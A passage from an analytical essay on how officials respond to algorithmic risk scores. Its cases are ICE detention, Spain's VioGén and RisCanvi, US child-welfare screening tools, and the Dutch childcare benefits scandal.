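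But courts also look at how often officials use the freedom they have on paper. Hellerstein cited a case in which a federal regulator had applied a schedule of fines more than 300 times and claimed to have departed from it only eight times. By that measure, the New York office was following what was very nearly a binding rule. The national data are less clear because the 5 percent includes people whom the tool had referred to a supervisor without advising detention. A better test is how often staff overrode advice to detain. They almost never did so before the edit, and did so only slightly more often afterward.

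Hellerstein did not decide whether the software edit was itself a rule. He inferred a policy from the office's decisions, and ICE had not argued that a no-release policy would be lawful. Talbert proposes that, in future cases, a system should count as a possible rule if officials must use it, it limits the lawful ways they can reason, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. ICE's tool might fail the last condition, because immigration judges don't see its recommendations. The test seems badly designed for this case, since it lets an agency avoid rulemaking by keeping its tool out of the record.

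### When the law leaves no release decision

Little is publicly known about how officers have used the tool in 2025 and 2026, or whether ICE has changed its settings again. The score may matter less than it did, however, because detention policy has changed so much. The tool recommends detention for anyone it identifies as subject to mandatory detention, whatever their risk. In fiscal year 2013 ICE still detained 80 percent of the people it arrested, and the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) blamed mandatory detention laws for the tool's failure to reduce detention.

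Evans and Koulish found that the software also wrongly classified people with removal charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had excluded those charges. ICE then told these people in its paperwork that they could not ask an immigration judge to review their detention.

In 2025 the government began to apply mandatory detention to people who had entered the country without authorization, even if they had lived there for years. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedents for immigration judges, endorsed this reading of the law in *Yajure Hurtado*. Many federal judges rejected it, and in February 2026 a federal court in California set the board's decision aside (*Order Granting Motion to Enforce and Vacating Yajure Hurtado*, 2026). Where officers follow the government's reading, they have no release decision to make for these people,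 so restoring the tool's release recommendation would not help the people detained.

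## Spain: police and prison staff who rarely depart from the score

ICE staff may have overridden their tool so rarely because the agency kept adjusting it to suit them. In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again, and prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Staff reportedly override these tools rarely too, accepting about 95 percent of each one's results. Critics take this as proof of rubber-stamping, but both figures are less reliable than they appear, and staff can also influence a score through the answers they enter.

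### From a woman's account to a risk level

The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. In July 2022, about 73,000 cases were active, and 2,839 officers were protecting the women in them, or about 26 women per officer.

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes the procedure as it stood in 2022. When a woman reports violence, an officer lets her tell her story freely and then answers 35 items about past violence, the man, her own vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. A secret formula weights the answers and produces one of five risk levels: no risk detected, low, medium, high or extreme. Police reassess the risk with a second form as the case develops.

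Each risk level brings a set of protective measures. At the lowest, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest she gets an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. If the form indicates no risk, police normally contact her again, reassess the case and then stop following it, unless a court order is in force. Judges, who decide on restraining orders and pretrial detention, give the level only limited weight.

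An officer can raise the risk level but not lower it. The designers wanted to miss as few women in danger as possible, so they accepted many false alarms.

### What the 95 percent figure counts

Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, studied VioGén from outside after the ministry did not take up its offer of a free internal audit. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic risk level in 95 percent of cases. But AlgorithmWatch attributes the same figure to a 2014 study, years before the audit. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) cites Eticas for its estimate that officers change the level in about 5 percent of cases. All three probably rely on a single count, which is now twelve years old.

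The figure also overstates how often officers agree with the system. Suppose they think 5 of every 100 risk levels are too low and 10 are too high. They can raise the 5 but cannot lower the 10, so the record shows 95 percent agreement even though the officers agreed with only 85 percent of the levels.

In 2025 Spain's Interior Ministry introduced a new protocol, Instruction 1/2025. It has trained police on the protocol and on VioGén 2, a new version of the system. Writing after the change, Martínez Cristóbal still says that officers can raise the risk level but not lower it. However, he takes this rule from the 2022 audit, which can't show whether the new version kept it or how often officers now raise the level.

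### Women killed after a low score

In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, who lived in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and stabbed her to death seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). According to the same article, the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

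Eticas counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had gone to the police but had not received a risk level that brings protection. VioGén started in 2007, so it may never have scored some of them. Outsiders can't produce a better count, because the public data on killings leave out the victims' VioGén risk levels.

These deaths are weak evidence that officers should have overruled the score. Between 2015 and 2021, men killed 362 partners or former partners, and 84 of these women had previously reported violence, or about 12 a year. In 2021, police had around 60,000 active cases at the two lowest risk levels. Even if all 12 women had been in that group, officers would have had to pick out one case in 5,000.

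The ministry responded in 2019 by adding a second scale, which uses 13 of the form's 35 items to estimate the risk of lethal violence. If that risk is high but the ordinary risk level is low or below, the software raises the ordinary level to medium or high and recommends that a court order a forensic assessment. This automated the correction that officers were supposed to make. In the old cases that researchers used to build the scale, it flagged just over 80 percent of the homicides, but only 19 percent of its alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts must be far lower in daily use, because homicide is much rarer there than in the sample.

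Martínez Garay's team was more worried about women born abroad. Relative to population, about five times as many women born abroad as women born in Spain were killed by men after reporting violence. Yet women born abroad were more overrepresented at the lowest risk levels than at the higher ones. Ministry officials replied that foreign women suffer fewer repeat attacks, and supplied data in which 9 percent of them had a new recorded incident within a year, compared with 18 percent of Spanish women. But police record a new attack mainly when the woman reports it, and women without a residence permit may be afraid to do so.

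### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's Justice Department has used RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk since 2009. Prisoners usually start with a 10-item screening, and those who score high on it or committed a violent crime get a 43-item assessment. The longer assessment rates several risks, including general and violent reoffending, as low, medium or high. Psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators interview the prisoner, in principle every six months, and enter the answers. About 100 of the 750 staff who use the tool are "validators", who confirm or change the risk level, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

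The prison uses the tool's result in its proposals on temporary leave, looser conditions and parole. Judges may review these proposals. *Can We Predict Crime?* (Castillo Ocaranza, 2024) calls the tool the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a parole request.

Jordi Camps, a department official, told AlgorithmWatch in an interview that the validators' risk level matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". His estimate does not measure how often high-risk prisoners get leave or low-risk prisoners are refused it, though he said both can happen.

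Lowering the risk level may not help the prisoner much. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites press reports of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave reasons, but prosecutors still quoted the original score to oppose release. Martínez Garay's team also found that prosecutors give great weight to medium and high scores. A validator who knows this has less reason to lower the level.

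*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit the department commissioned from Dribia Data Research, found that the tool's cut-offs keep false alarms low. The full version rated 6 percent of the people who did not reoffend as high risk, but only 19 percent of those who did. It showed no serious bias by sex, age or nationality, although the short screening made more errors about foreigners when predicting reoffending.

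Eticas also audited RisCanvi and, according to Euronews (2024), described it as "not trusted by many of those who work with it". But Castillo Ocaranza writes that prison officials regard it well. If Eticas is right, many staff follow the tool's scores for some reason other than trust.

### Is it rubber-stamping?

Martínez Cristóbal thinks staff have given up their own judgment. He attributes this to heavy workloads, the extra report that police must write when they disagree with VioGén, and fear of blame. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Eticas audit likewise reports that officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked.

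Fear of blame does not explain well why police rarely change VioGén's risk levels. Martínez Cristóbal imagines an official who lowers an abuser's risk level and is blamed for the next attack, but police can only raise the level. If they mainly feared blame, they would raise it often, because an officer is unlikely to get into trouble for protecting a woman too much. Fear of blame better explains why prison staff rarely change scores, because they can lower a score and a released prisoner may reoffend.

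Another reason staff rarely change the result may be that their own answers have already influenced it. A VioGén form asks whether the man is excessively jealous and whether he has forced the woman to have sex. If she agreed to sex without protest because her last refusal led to hours of screaming, one officer would tick the box for forced sex and another would not. Two police officers and the head of a forensic unit told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item requires a judgment like this. The officers also described a prejudice that undocumented women invent violence to get a residence permit. An officer who believes this could tick fewer boxes and produce a low score without overriding anything.

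Staff may also agree with the tool because it is usually right. In a 2019 study of 7,147 reports, 91 percent of the women VioGén rated as low risk or lower had no new incident on record within about ten months, only about five points more than the share among all the women. Of those rated medium risk or above, only 17 percent had a new incident. Police protection may have prevented others, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings.

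In Singh and Castillo's data, RisCanvi was also only slightly more accurate than a tool that cleared everyone would have been. It correctly classified 71.5 percent of the people released in 2019, and 71 percent of those released did not reoffend. It marked only about 8 percent as likely to reoffend, so staff who also consider most prisoners safe will usually agree with it, whatever they think of the difficult cases.

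Castillo told El País (2021) that people given the 43 answers predict reoffending about as well as the tool. Staff might therefore reach many of the same results without it. But he also found that the tool tends to be more lenient than human experts. If validators really agree with it 95 percent of the time, some of them are probably setting aside their own harsher judgments.

The ministry and the Catalan department could test these explanations:

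| Why staff rarely change the level | What would show it |
|---|---|
| They defer to the score | Ratings they record before seeing the score differ from it much more often than their final ratings |
| They would have reached the same result anyway | Ratings they record before seeing the score already match it about 95 percent of the time |
| They shape the score through their answers | Two officers who watch the same interview fill in the form differently, or many totals fall just past a cut-off |
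| Changing the level takes too much work | Police change it more often in stations, chosen at random, that drop the extra report |

More than one of these could be true. Researchers could also show staff deliberately wrong scores, as in experiments on automation bias. Some data on the answers may already exist, because since 2020 judges have been able to ask forensic staff to repeat the police assessment. But a woman may be calmer and say more a few days later, so a different result doesn't mean the police officer made a mistake.

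### When equally accurate models disagree

A tool's score also depends on which model its designers chose. Singh and Castillo studied 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons and built 78 simple scoring models that were similarly accurate but weighted the same facts very differently. They tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random classified about 91 percent of these people the same way. For roughly 30 percent, at least one of the 78 gave a different result from the rest, mostly because the person's score was close to the cut-off.

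The agreement could have been much lower. If each model were wrong about 35 percent of people and the models' errors overlapped as little as possible, two models picked at random would agree only about 54 percent of the time. In practice, the models mostly made mistakes about the same people.

These results provide a rough benchmark for how often validators might disagree with RisCanvi. Two equally accurate models classify about 9 percent of people differently, while validators reportedly disagree with RisCanvi on at most 5 percent. Someone who forms an independent view should differ from a model at least as often as a second model does, so the validators' lower rate hints at deference. The evidence is weak, though, because RisCanvi puts so many prisoners on the same side of its cut-off that even independent judgments would often match it.

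Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models produces. They base this on the criminal-law principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Castillo (2026) publicized the policy in November with the words "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". Prisoners can't see the scoring formula, so they can't object that an equally good one would have rated them as safer. Under the policy, they would get the lower rating without having to object.

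Applying the error rates from the 2019 test to 1,000 releases, of whom 290 reoffend, shows the price:

| Method | Reoffenders missed | Other people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 244 | 37 |
| A new scoring model on its own | 49 | 305 |
| Lowest risk from the 78 models | 90 | 197 |

The policy produces 108 fewer false alarms than a single new model but misses 41 more reoffenders. It is much harsher than RisCanvi, the current tool, marking 397 people as likely to reoffend compared with 83. However, the count of 83 seems to treat "medium" risk as safe, which prosecutors do not. Giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt when the models disagree would therefore not make the system more lenient if the department also adopted the new models' stricter cut-off.

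## Child protection offices: what caseworkers say and do when they see a score

The Spanish figures show how often staff change a score, but not what they thought before they saw it. American child protection offices provide some of the missing evidence, because researchers have recorded caseworkers there discussing scores and have randomly chosen which cases came with one.

Someone, often a teacher, doctor or police officer, calls a hotline to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator to the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). This is a selection decision, since nobody has yet established whether the parents did anything wrong. In the two Colorado counties described below, a small team makes this decision, usually within about 15 minutes. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will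 remove the child from home within two years. The score draws mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and leaves out the new allegation.

### What caseworkers said about the score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed verbatim transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, which the county calls referrals, and a random subset went to teams that could see the score. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, reached a view, and only then looked up the score. The transcripts therefore show the decision officials were going to make without the score, which override statistics leave out.

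The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed that decision. In one, a team was about to screen out an unclear allegation of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and reconsidered because nobody could rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts. In the other, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

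When the score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers said so and moved on. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 scale. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. Another team, unsure about a complex case, gave little weight to an 8, although a score below 9 was fairly reassuring because it meant less than a 5 percent chance of removal. Caseworkers never discussed the percentage displayed next to the score. The scale sorts children into twenty groups by rank, and the risk rises steeply only near the top, reaching 35 percent at a score of 20. Caseworkers might have responded differently if the screen had displayed only the percentage.

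When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they discounted it, usually for one of three reasons. Some said the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. Others suspected that particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, raised the score too much, and that the tool could not take into account that the parents had been sober for two weeks. The third complaint was that the tool lacked context. Caseworkers knew whether a family was already getting help and which reports to distrust, such as those from divorcing parents.

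Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did ignore the new report. Others were guesses, as when caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although this tool did not use them. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials. They also objected only to scores they disagreed with. If a score is unreliable because it omits the new allegation, it is just as unreliable when it supports the team's decision.

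Eiermann and colleagues saw no organized resistance to the tool. One caseworker summed up the general attitude: "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." But the county had only recently introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

### Fewer injuries, but no more investigations

A randomized trial in another Colorado county suggests that the score protected children, although it seems almost irrelevant in the Douglas County transcripts. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose cases came up between November 2020 and March 2022. A computer assigned each household at random to have its scores visible or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases in which they could see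 it.

Children whose scores caseworkers could see later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, children who went into foster care were 0.46 standard deviations worse on this index than the other children. The evidence is promising but not overwhelming, because a difference in injuries this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if the tool had no effect, and the trial detected no change in repeat reports or removals.

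The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. The children they screened out went on to have fewer harm-related hospital visits, and investigators found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent. The teams screened in about 30 percent of cases with or without the tool, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before.

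Suppose two families both have a score of 18, and the team can investigate only one. The agency looked into the first family last month and found nothing new. A violent partner has just moved back in with the second. Investigating the second family instead of the first changes neither the number of investigations nor the average score of the families investigated, but it could prevent an injury.

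Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. When teams could see the score, the notes more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have had the same effect by reminding teams to think about the family's history.

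These results weaken one of the tests in the Douglas County study. Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions, and took this to confirm that scores seldom changed them. Grimon and Mills also found almost no association, but their trial shows that access to the score changed which children the teams chose. The transcripts are better evidence because they record the team's view before and after seeing the score.

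The difference between the counties may be partly due to when teams saw the score. In Douglas County, teams looked at it after they had reached a view. In the trial, teams heard the allegation, looked at the score and then deliberated, so the score could influence which questions they asked. Neither study varied the order, so nobody has tested this explanation.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions. The trial couldn't test this directly, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Even with assumptions that favored the tool, it did not clearly do better than the teams that could see the score. Requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would also have helped little. The children with that score whom teams screened out were almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the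 harm index when teams didn't have the tool, but only 0.1 worse when they did, so teams with the tool were already catching most of the children whom such a rule would protect.

### A weaker effect that faded

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. It reports that teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk children and more often sent such cases to a less intrusive track than a formal investigation. The effects were concentrated in the first months after the county introduced the tool in December 2021. They then faded, like the effect of Kentucky's bail recommendation, even though teams were consulting the tool more often. Staff may have learned from the tool or begun to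 ignore it.

This is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Morning teams screened in 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, so the teams probably differed in more than their access to the score. The paper describes a design that compares the two groups before and after the tool was introduced, but its limitations section says that unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible.

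The size of the effect also depends on the method. Teams that used the tool screened in about 14 percentage points fewer of the children in the "low" risk category, or 9 points fewer after adjustment for the supervisor, the date and the details of the case. But teams chose whether to use it, so a fairer comparison is between cases with and without an available score. With the same adjustments, that comparison shows a reduction of only about 4 points at the two lowest risk levels, which may be due to chance. Vaithianathan also helped build the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, so she has a stake in how such systems are judged.

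The county's screen showed the risk categories in colors from green to red, with no instructions on what to do about each color. Teams were more likely to screen in a child whose score was just above the boundary between orange and red than one whose score was just below it. The other color boundaries did not have this effect. This fits the habit in Douglas County of noticing only extreme scores.

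Scores had more effect on decisions in Northampton County than in Douglas County, where they seldom changed them. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomized trial in Northampton, covering 4,752 referrals, that gave the score to supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

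### When the score was wrong

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version predicted whether the agency would remove a child and whether someone would report the child again. It displayed the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, a call screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the case out.

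The county later stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by its Department of Human Services. A family with hostile neighbors, for example, might attract many reports. Because the designers of the first version chose to predict repeat reports, it would have raised that family's score whatever the parents did.

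After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners had been seeing some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used recalculated scores to compare how screeners responded to correct and incorrect ones. Screeners' decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after it arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

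When the tool in Allegheny County showed screeners a wrong score, their decisions matched the correct score better than the one on the screen, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Suppose two families both have a 6 on the screen. The first score is correct, but the second should be 15 because the tool has counted the family's four earlier investigations as zero. Screeners who deferred blindly would treat the two families alike. The Allegheny screeners could look up the correct records themselves, and they also knew what the caller had said.

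This is good evidence against blind deference, but it doesn't show that screeners could tell when a score was wrong. A screener who reads about four earlier investigations will worry about the child even if she doesn't notice that the score is too low. Most of the errors were also small, and the file contradicted them. But if a score is wrong because the tool learned from biased decisions, the file may contain those same decisions and appear to support the score. The researchers compared screeners' decisions with the correct score, not with what later happened to the children, so the study can't show that the overrides kept anyone safe.

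*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), an extended analysis by the same researchers, found a slight automation bias, or tendency to defer to the tool, in cases that needed a supervisor's approval to screen out. Screeners still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases. Measures that make staff hesitate before overriding a high score may also make them slightly more likely to accept a wrong one.

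### Overrides and racial disparity

Fogliato and colleagues also compared the racial gap in Allegheny County's actual decisions with the gap that would have resulted from following the score alone. The actual gap was substantially smaller, mainly because screeners relied on other information. Unlike judges in Kentucky, the screeners did not override the score at different rates for different racial groups.

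The overrides kept the tool from widening the gap, which was about the same after the tool arrived as before. However, this finding is disputed. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that the same tool reduced disparities between Black and white children.

In Grimon and Mills's trial, seeing the score seems to have reduced a racial disparity in caseworkers' decisions about whom to investigate. Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores when caseworkers didn't see the score, but the rates were about the same when they did. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills also estimate that following the tool alone would have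 led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose to investigate, without protecting them any better.

### Why fraud offices and courts may be different

The Colorado teams discussed each case, and in the trial they had to agree unanimously. A caseworker who wanted to dismiss a score had to explain why to colleagues who could object, whereas judges and benefits officers usually decide alone. Grimon and Mills couldn't compare teams with individuals, but some racial and social gaps narrowed more when larger teams had the score. Team size was not random, so other differences between the teams may explain this.

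Child protection staff also had a fresh allegation that was not in the tool's data. Grimon and Mills think this helped, because everyone knew the score was incomplete and the team had something to add. A judge at a bail hearing has the police account, although some tools already count the current charge. A fraud investigator who received a file only because of a flag may have no such account, and may have to check the flag against the same records that produced it.

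Finally, the Colorado teams discussed children with low scores as well as high ones, so they could still send an investigator to a child whom the tool had rated as low risk. Officials in a fraud office that checks only flagged claims cannot catch the cases that the tool misses.

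## The Dutch tax office and the childcare benefits scandal

Officials at the Dutch tax office mostly see cases that software has selected. The office also pays childcare benefit, and in 2013 it began to use a risk score to choose which applications an official should check. The office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay everything they had received. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The repayment rule that ruined families applied to parents however the office had found them, although people often describe the affair as a scandal about an algorithm. The algorithm did give foreign parents higher risk scores.

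### Ordinary tax returns

Software decides about nine in ten income tax returns and sets the rest aside for an official. Much of the work is automated before that point. Zouridis and colleagues describe how employers' payroll software calculates and withholds the tax on wages, and how the figures reach the tax office through a social security agency. The office fills in the return, and the taxpayer only has to check it. About 3.5 million other people pay tax on their wages but don't have to file.

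The decision on a tax return also sets the person's official income, which goes into a national database. Other agencies use that figure to calculate means-tested benefits. Unless the family notices, an employer's mistake can therefore change what they receive without any official having looked at the figure.

### How the benefits model chose its cases

About 583,000 households receive childcare benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax office pays the benefit in advance, usually before checking anything, and works out the final amount later. This is convenient for parents but also attracts fraud. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and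 sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had wanted more action against fraud since 2011, and this case increased the pressure.

The office trained its risk classification model on past applications it had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, including the number of children, the distance between home and nursery, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

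Every month the software scored all the applications. An employee told the authority that the 100 with the highest scores went to officials, and the rest automatically became formal decisions unless something else had flagged them. The office also gave a different account, in which officials checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then the next highest. Under the first account, the cut-off rose and fell with the number of risky applications, while under the second it was mostly fixed and the workload varied.

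The head of the benefits division said the aim was to catch mistakes before the money went out, so that parents would not face large repayments later, which was a reasonable aim. The office also insisted that the model looked for incorrect applications, not fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) rejects this distinction, because the office's own policy documents described such checks as a way to spot both errors and abuse early. The distinction also matters because a contract with a missing signature and a forged invoice both make an application incorrect, so a model trained on both will pick out parents who struggle with forms as well as parents who cheat.

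### The citizenship indicator

A foreign parent scored higher than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application. The model treated all foreign nationalities alike and counted dual nationals as Dutch if one of their nationalities was Dutch. As the office pointed out, being foreign was never enough for a high score without other indicators, but it could still determine who was checked. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8. If a Dutch mother scores 0.78 and a Polish mother with the same job, nursery and income scores 0.81, an official checks only the Polish mother.

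Nationality is somewhat relevant to childcare benefit, because foreign applicants must live in the Netherlands lawfully. But a Pole registered with a Dutch municipality meets this condition, and so does a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that the tax office could have predicted entitlement more accurately by combining nationality with registration or residence status. It therefore found that using nationality alone was unnecessary and so unlawful, and that it was also discriminatory.

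The finance minister later explained that the office had added the indicator because of what staff found in earlier checks, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined him. This could be the selective labels problem again. If staff had checked foreign parents more often, they would have found more of their mistakes, and a model trained on the results would have rated foreign parents as riskier even if they made no more mistakes than other parents.

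The office said it had used the indicator since 2013. The authority could confirm its use only from March 2016, because the office had not documented how it trained the model before then. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes, not because anyone had decided that it was unfair. The office thought better application forms and public information had reduced the number of errors.

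The office did not tell its regulator either. In July 2017 it assured the regulator that it did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The head of the benefits division corrected this statement in April 2019.

### What the official was told

The official who received a file knew that the model had selected it but could not see which indicators had raised the score. She could compare the data with other records, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to the counter. Payment could stop during these checks. If she was satisfied, she released the application and the parent received the money, including any arrears.

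Formally, the official could decide that nothing was wrong. Because of this human review, the authority concluded that the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply to the model.

Officials could less easily use that freedom well without knowing the reasons for the score. Suppose a father's application scores high mainly because the nursery is 40 kilometers from his home. An official who knows this can ask one question and learn that he works next door to the nursery, but one who doesn't has to go through the contract, the hours and the payments. The more she examines, the more likely she is to find some small defect, which under the rules of the time could be enough to take away the whole benefit.

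Officials also had an incentive to be suspicious. Amnesty International reports that the office had to show that its anti-fraud methods, including the model, recovered enough money to pay for themselves. Clearing a parent recovered no money. Officials could also label a parent a fraudster for any error, however minor. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, perhaps partly because officials did not know why the software had picked those parents.

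### The fraud register

The tax office kept a separate register of suspected fraud, called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Staff used it to record tips and suspicions about people, many of them unverified. These entries stayed in the register, whereas a parent's risk score could change with the next application because the model scored each application. When the office switched the register off in February 2020, it held the names of about 270,000 people.

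An entry could count against someone years later, for example when they asked to repay a debt in installments. The official handling that request might know nothing about the suspicion except that a colleague had recorded it. People on the list generally did not know they were on it, so they could not ask anyone to correct their entries.

### Investigations of childcare agencies

The tax office suspected many parents whom the model had not selected. In 2013 it set up a team, known as CAF, to pursue people who organized fraud on behalf of others, and the team concentrated on childcare agencies. An investigation started with a tip from the police, the municipal health service or another part of the tax office, for example that a childminder was looking after too many children or that several parents had logged in from the same internet address.

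Staff then pulled the records of all the parents connected with the tip, including their nationalities, and summarized them in a document called a quick-scan. They thought a group with a lot in common might be a sign of organized fraud. Staff met every two weeks to decide what to do next. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that there was no fixed policy for these decisions and that staff relied mainly on their expertise and experience. Staff sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores as extra information, but the office said it did not use the model to choose these cases.

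Traditional street-level discretion also led to discrimination. In January 2014 the benefits division heard that between 120 and 150 people had filed tax returns with false deductions for gifts. The returns came from one internet address, which the tax office traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Investigators suspected that somebody was taking advantage of these taxpayers. In response, the benefits division retrieved data on every Ghanaian citizen who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 who had claimed childcare benefit. The authority never found out why a tip about at most 150 people had led to such a broad search. In February 2014 the division did the same with 363 Bulgarian applicants.

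The quick-scan found no clear connection between Ghanaian nationality and abuse, and suggested that any pattern had more to do with where people lived. Amnesty International writes that the tip led to an investigation of all 6,047. The tax office says it took the matter no further, but the authority could not confirm this. It is certain only that staff retrieved the data.

It is also harder to tell whether nationality affected decisions here than in the model, where it changed the score. The authority read the minutes of the fortnightly meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality influenced the next steps. But staff kept no minutes before 2018, so nobody can check the team's first years. Officials' language suggests prejudice. According to Amnesty International, some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" and picked these families out by hand.

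### Losing everything over a small mistake

The same repayment rule applied whether a parent came to the office's attention through the model or through her childcare agency. The government reimbursed part of the cost of childcare, from a third for high earners to 96 percent for families on low incomes, and parents paid the rest. If a parent paid her share late or incompletely, or if the contract lacked a signature, the office could reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments.

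In a hypothetical case, a year of childcare costs €12,500. A mother on a low income receives €12,000 in benefit and owes the nursery the other €500, but she pays only €400 of it. If she had to repay only the benefit for the unpaid €100, she would owe the tax office €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes the full €12,000. A high earner who made the same mistake would owe only about €4,200, because she would have received only that much in benefit. Even without an algorithm, the rule was therefore hardest on the people who could least afford it.

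Under a second rule, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence if a parent it had labeled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Nobody checked whether the assumption was true. Parents with this second label could not repay in installments, so the mother in the example would have to repay €12,000 at once. According to Amnesty International, the office used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

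The threshold required no machine learning and probably did more damage than many predictive models. Someone in the organization chose this cut-off, just as people choose the cut-offs in bail tools.

### Who could have acted differently

| What harmed parents | Who could have departed from it |
|---|---|
| The model sent their application to an official | The designers could have changed the indicators; the official could have cleared the file |
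| Staff investigated their childcare agency | The staff at the fortnightly meeting, who had no fixed policy to follow |
| The office reclaimed the whole benefit | The office's leadership, ministers, parliament and the courts |
| The office refused a payment plan above €3,000 | The managers who set the threshold |

Officials who sympathized with a parent had the least discretion over the third of these problems, the demand for full repayment. For years the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted the tax office's view that the law required full repayment. The court reversed its position on October 23, 2019. From then on, a parent who had paid part of the childcare costs could keep the corresponding part of the benefit, and the office could reduce a repayment if the consequences would be disproportionate.

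The court did this by reinterpreting the existing law, which means the statute had allowed leniency all along. Officials could not use that leniency while the court and their own organization agreed that it did not exist. A court had corrected the programmers' reading of the rules on student grants, but in the benefits case the courts made the same mistake as the tax office, so appealing to them helped a parent no more than pleading with her caseworker.

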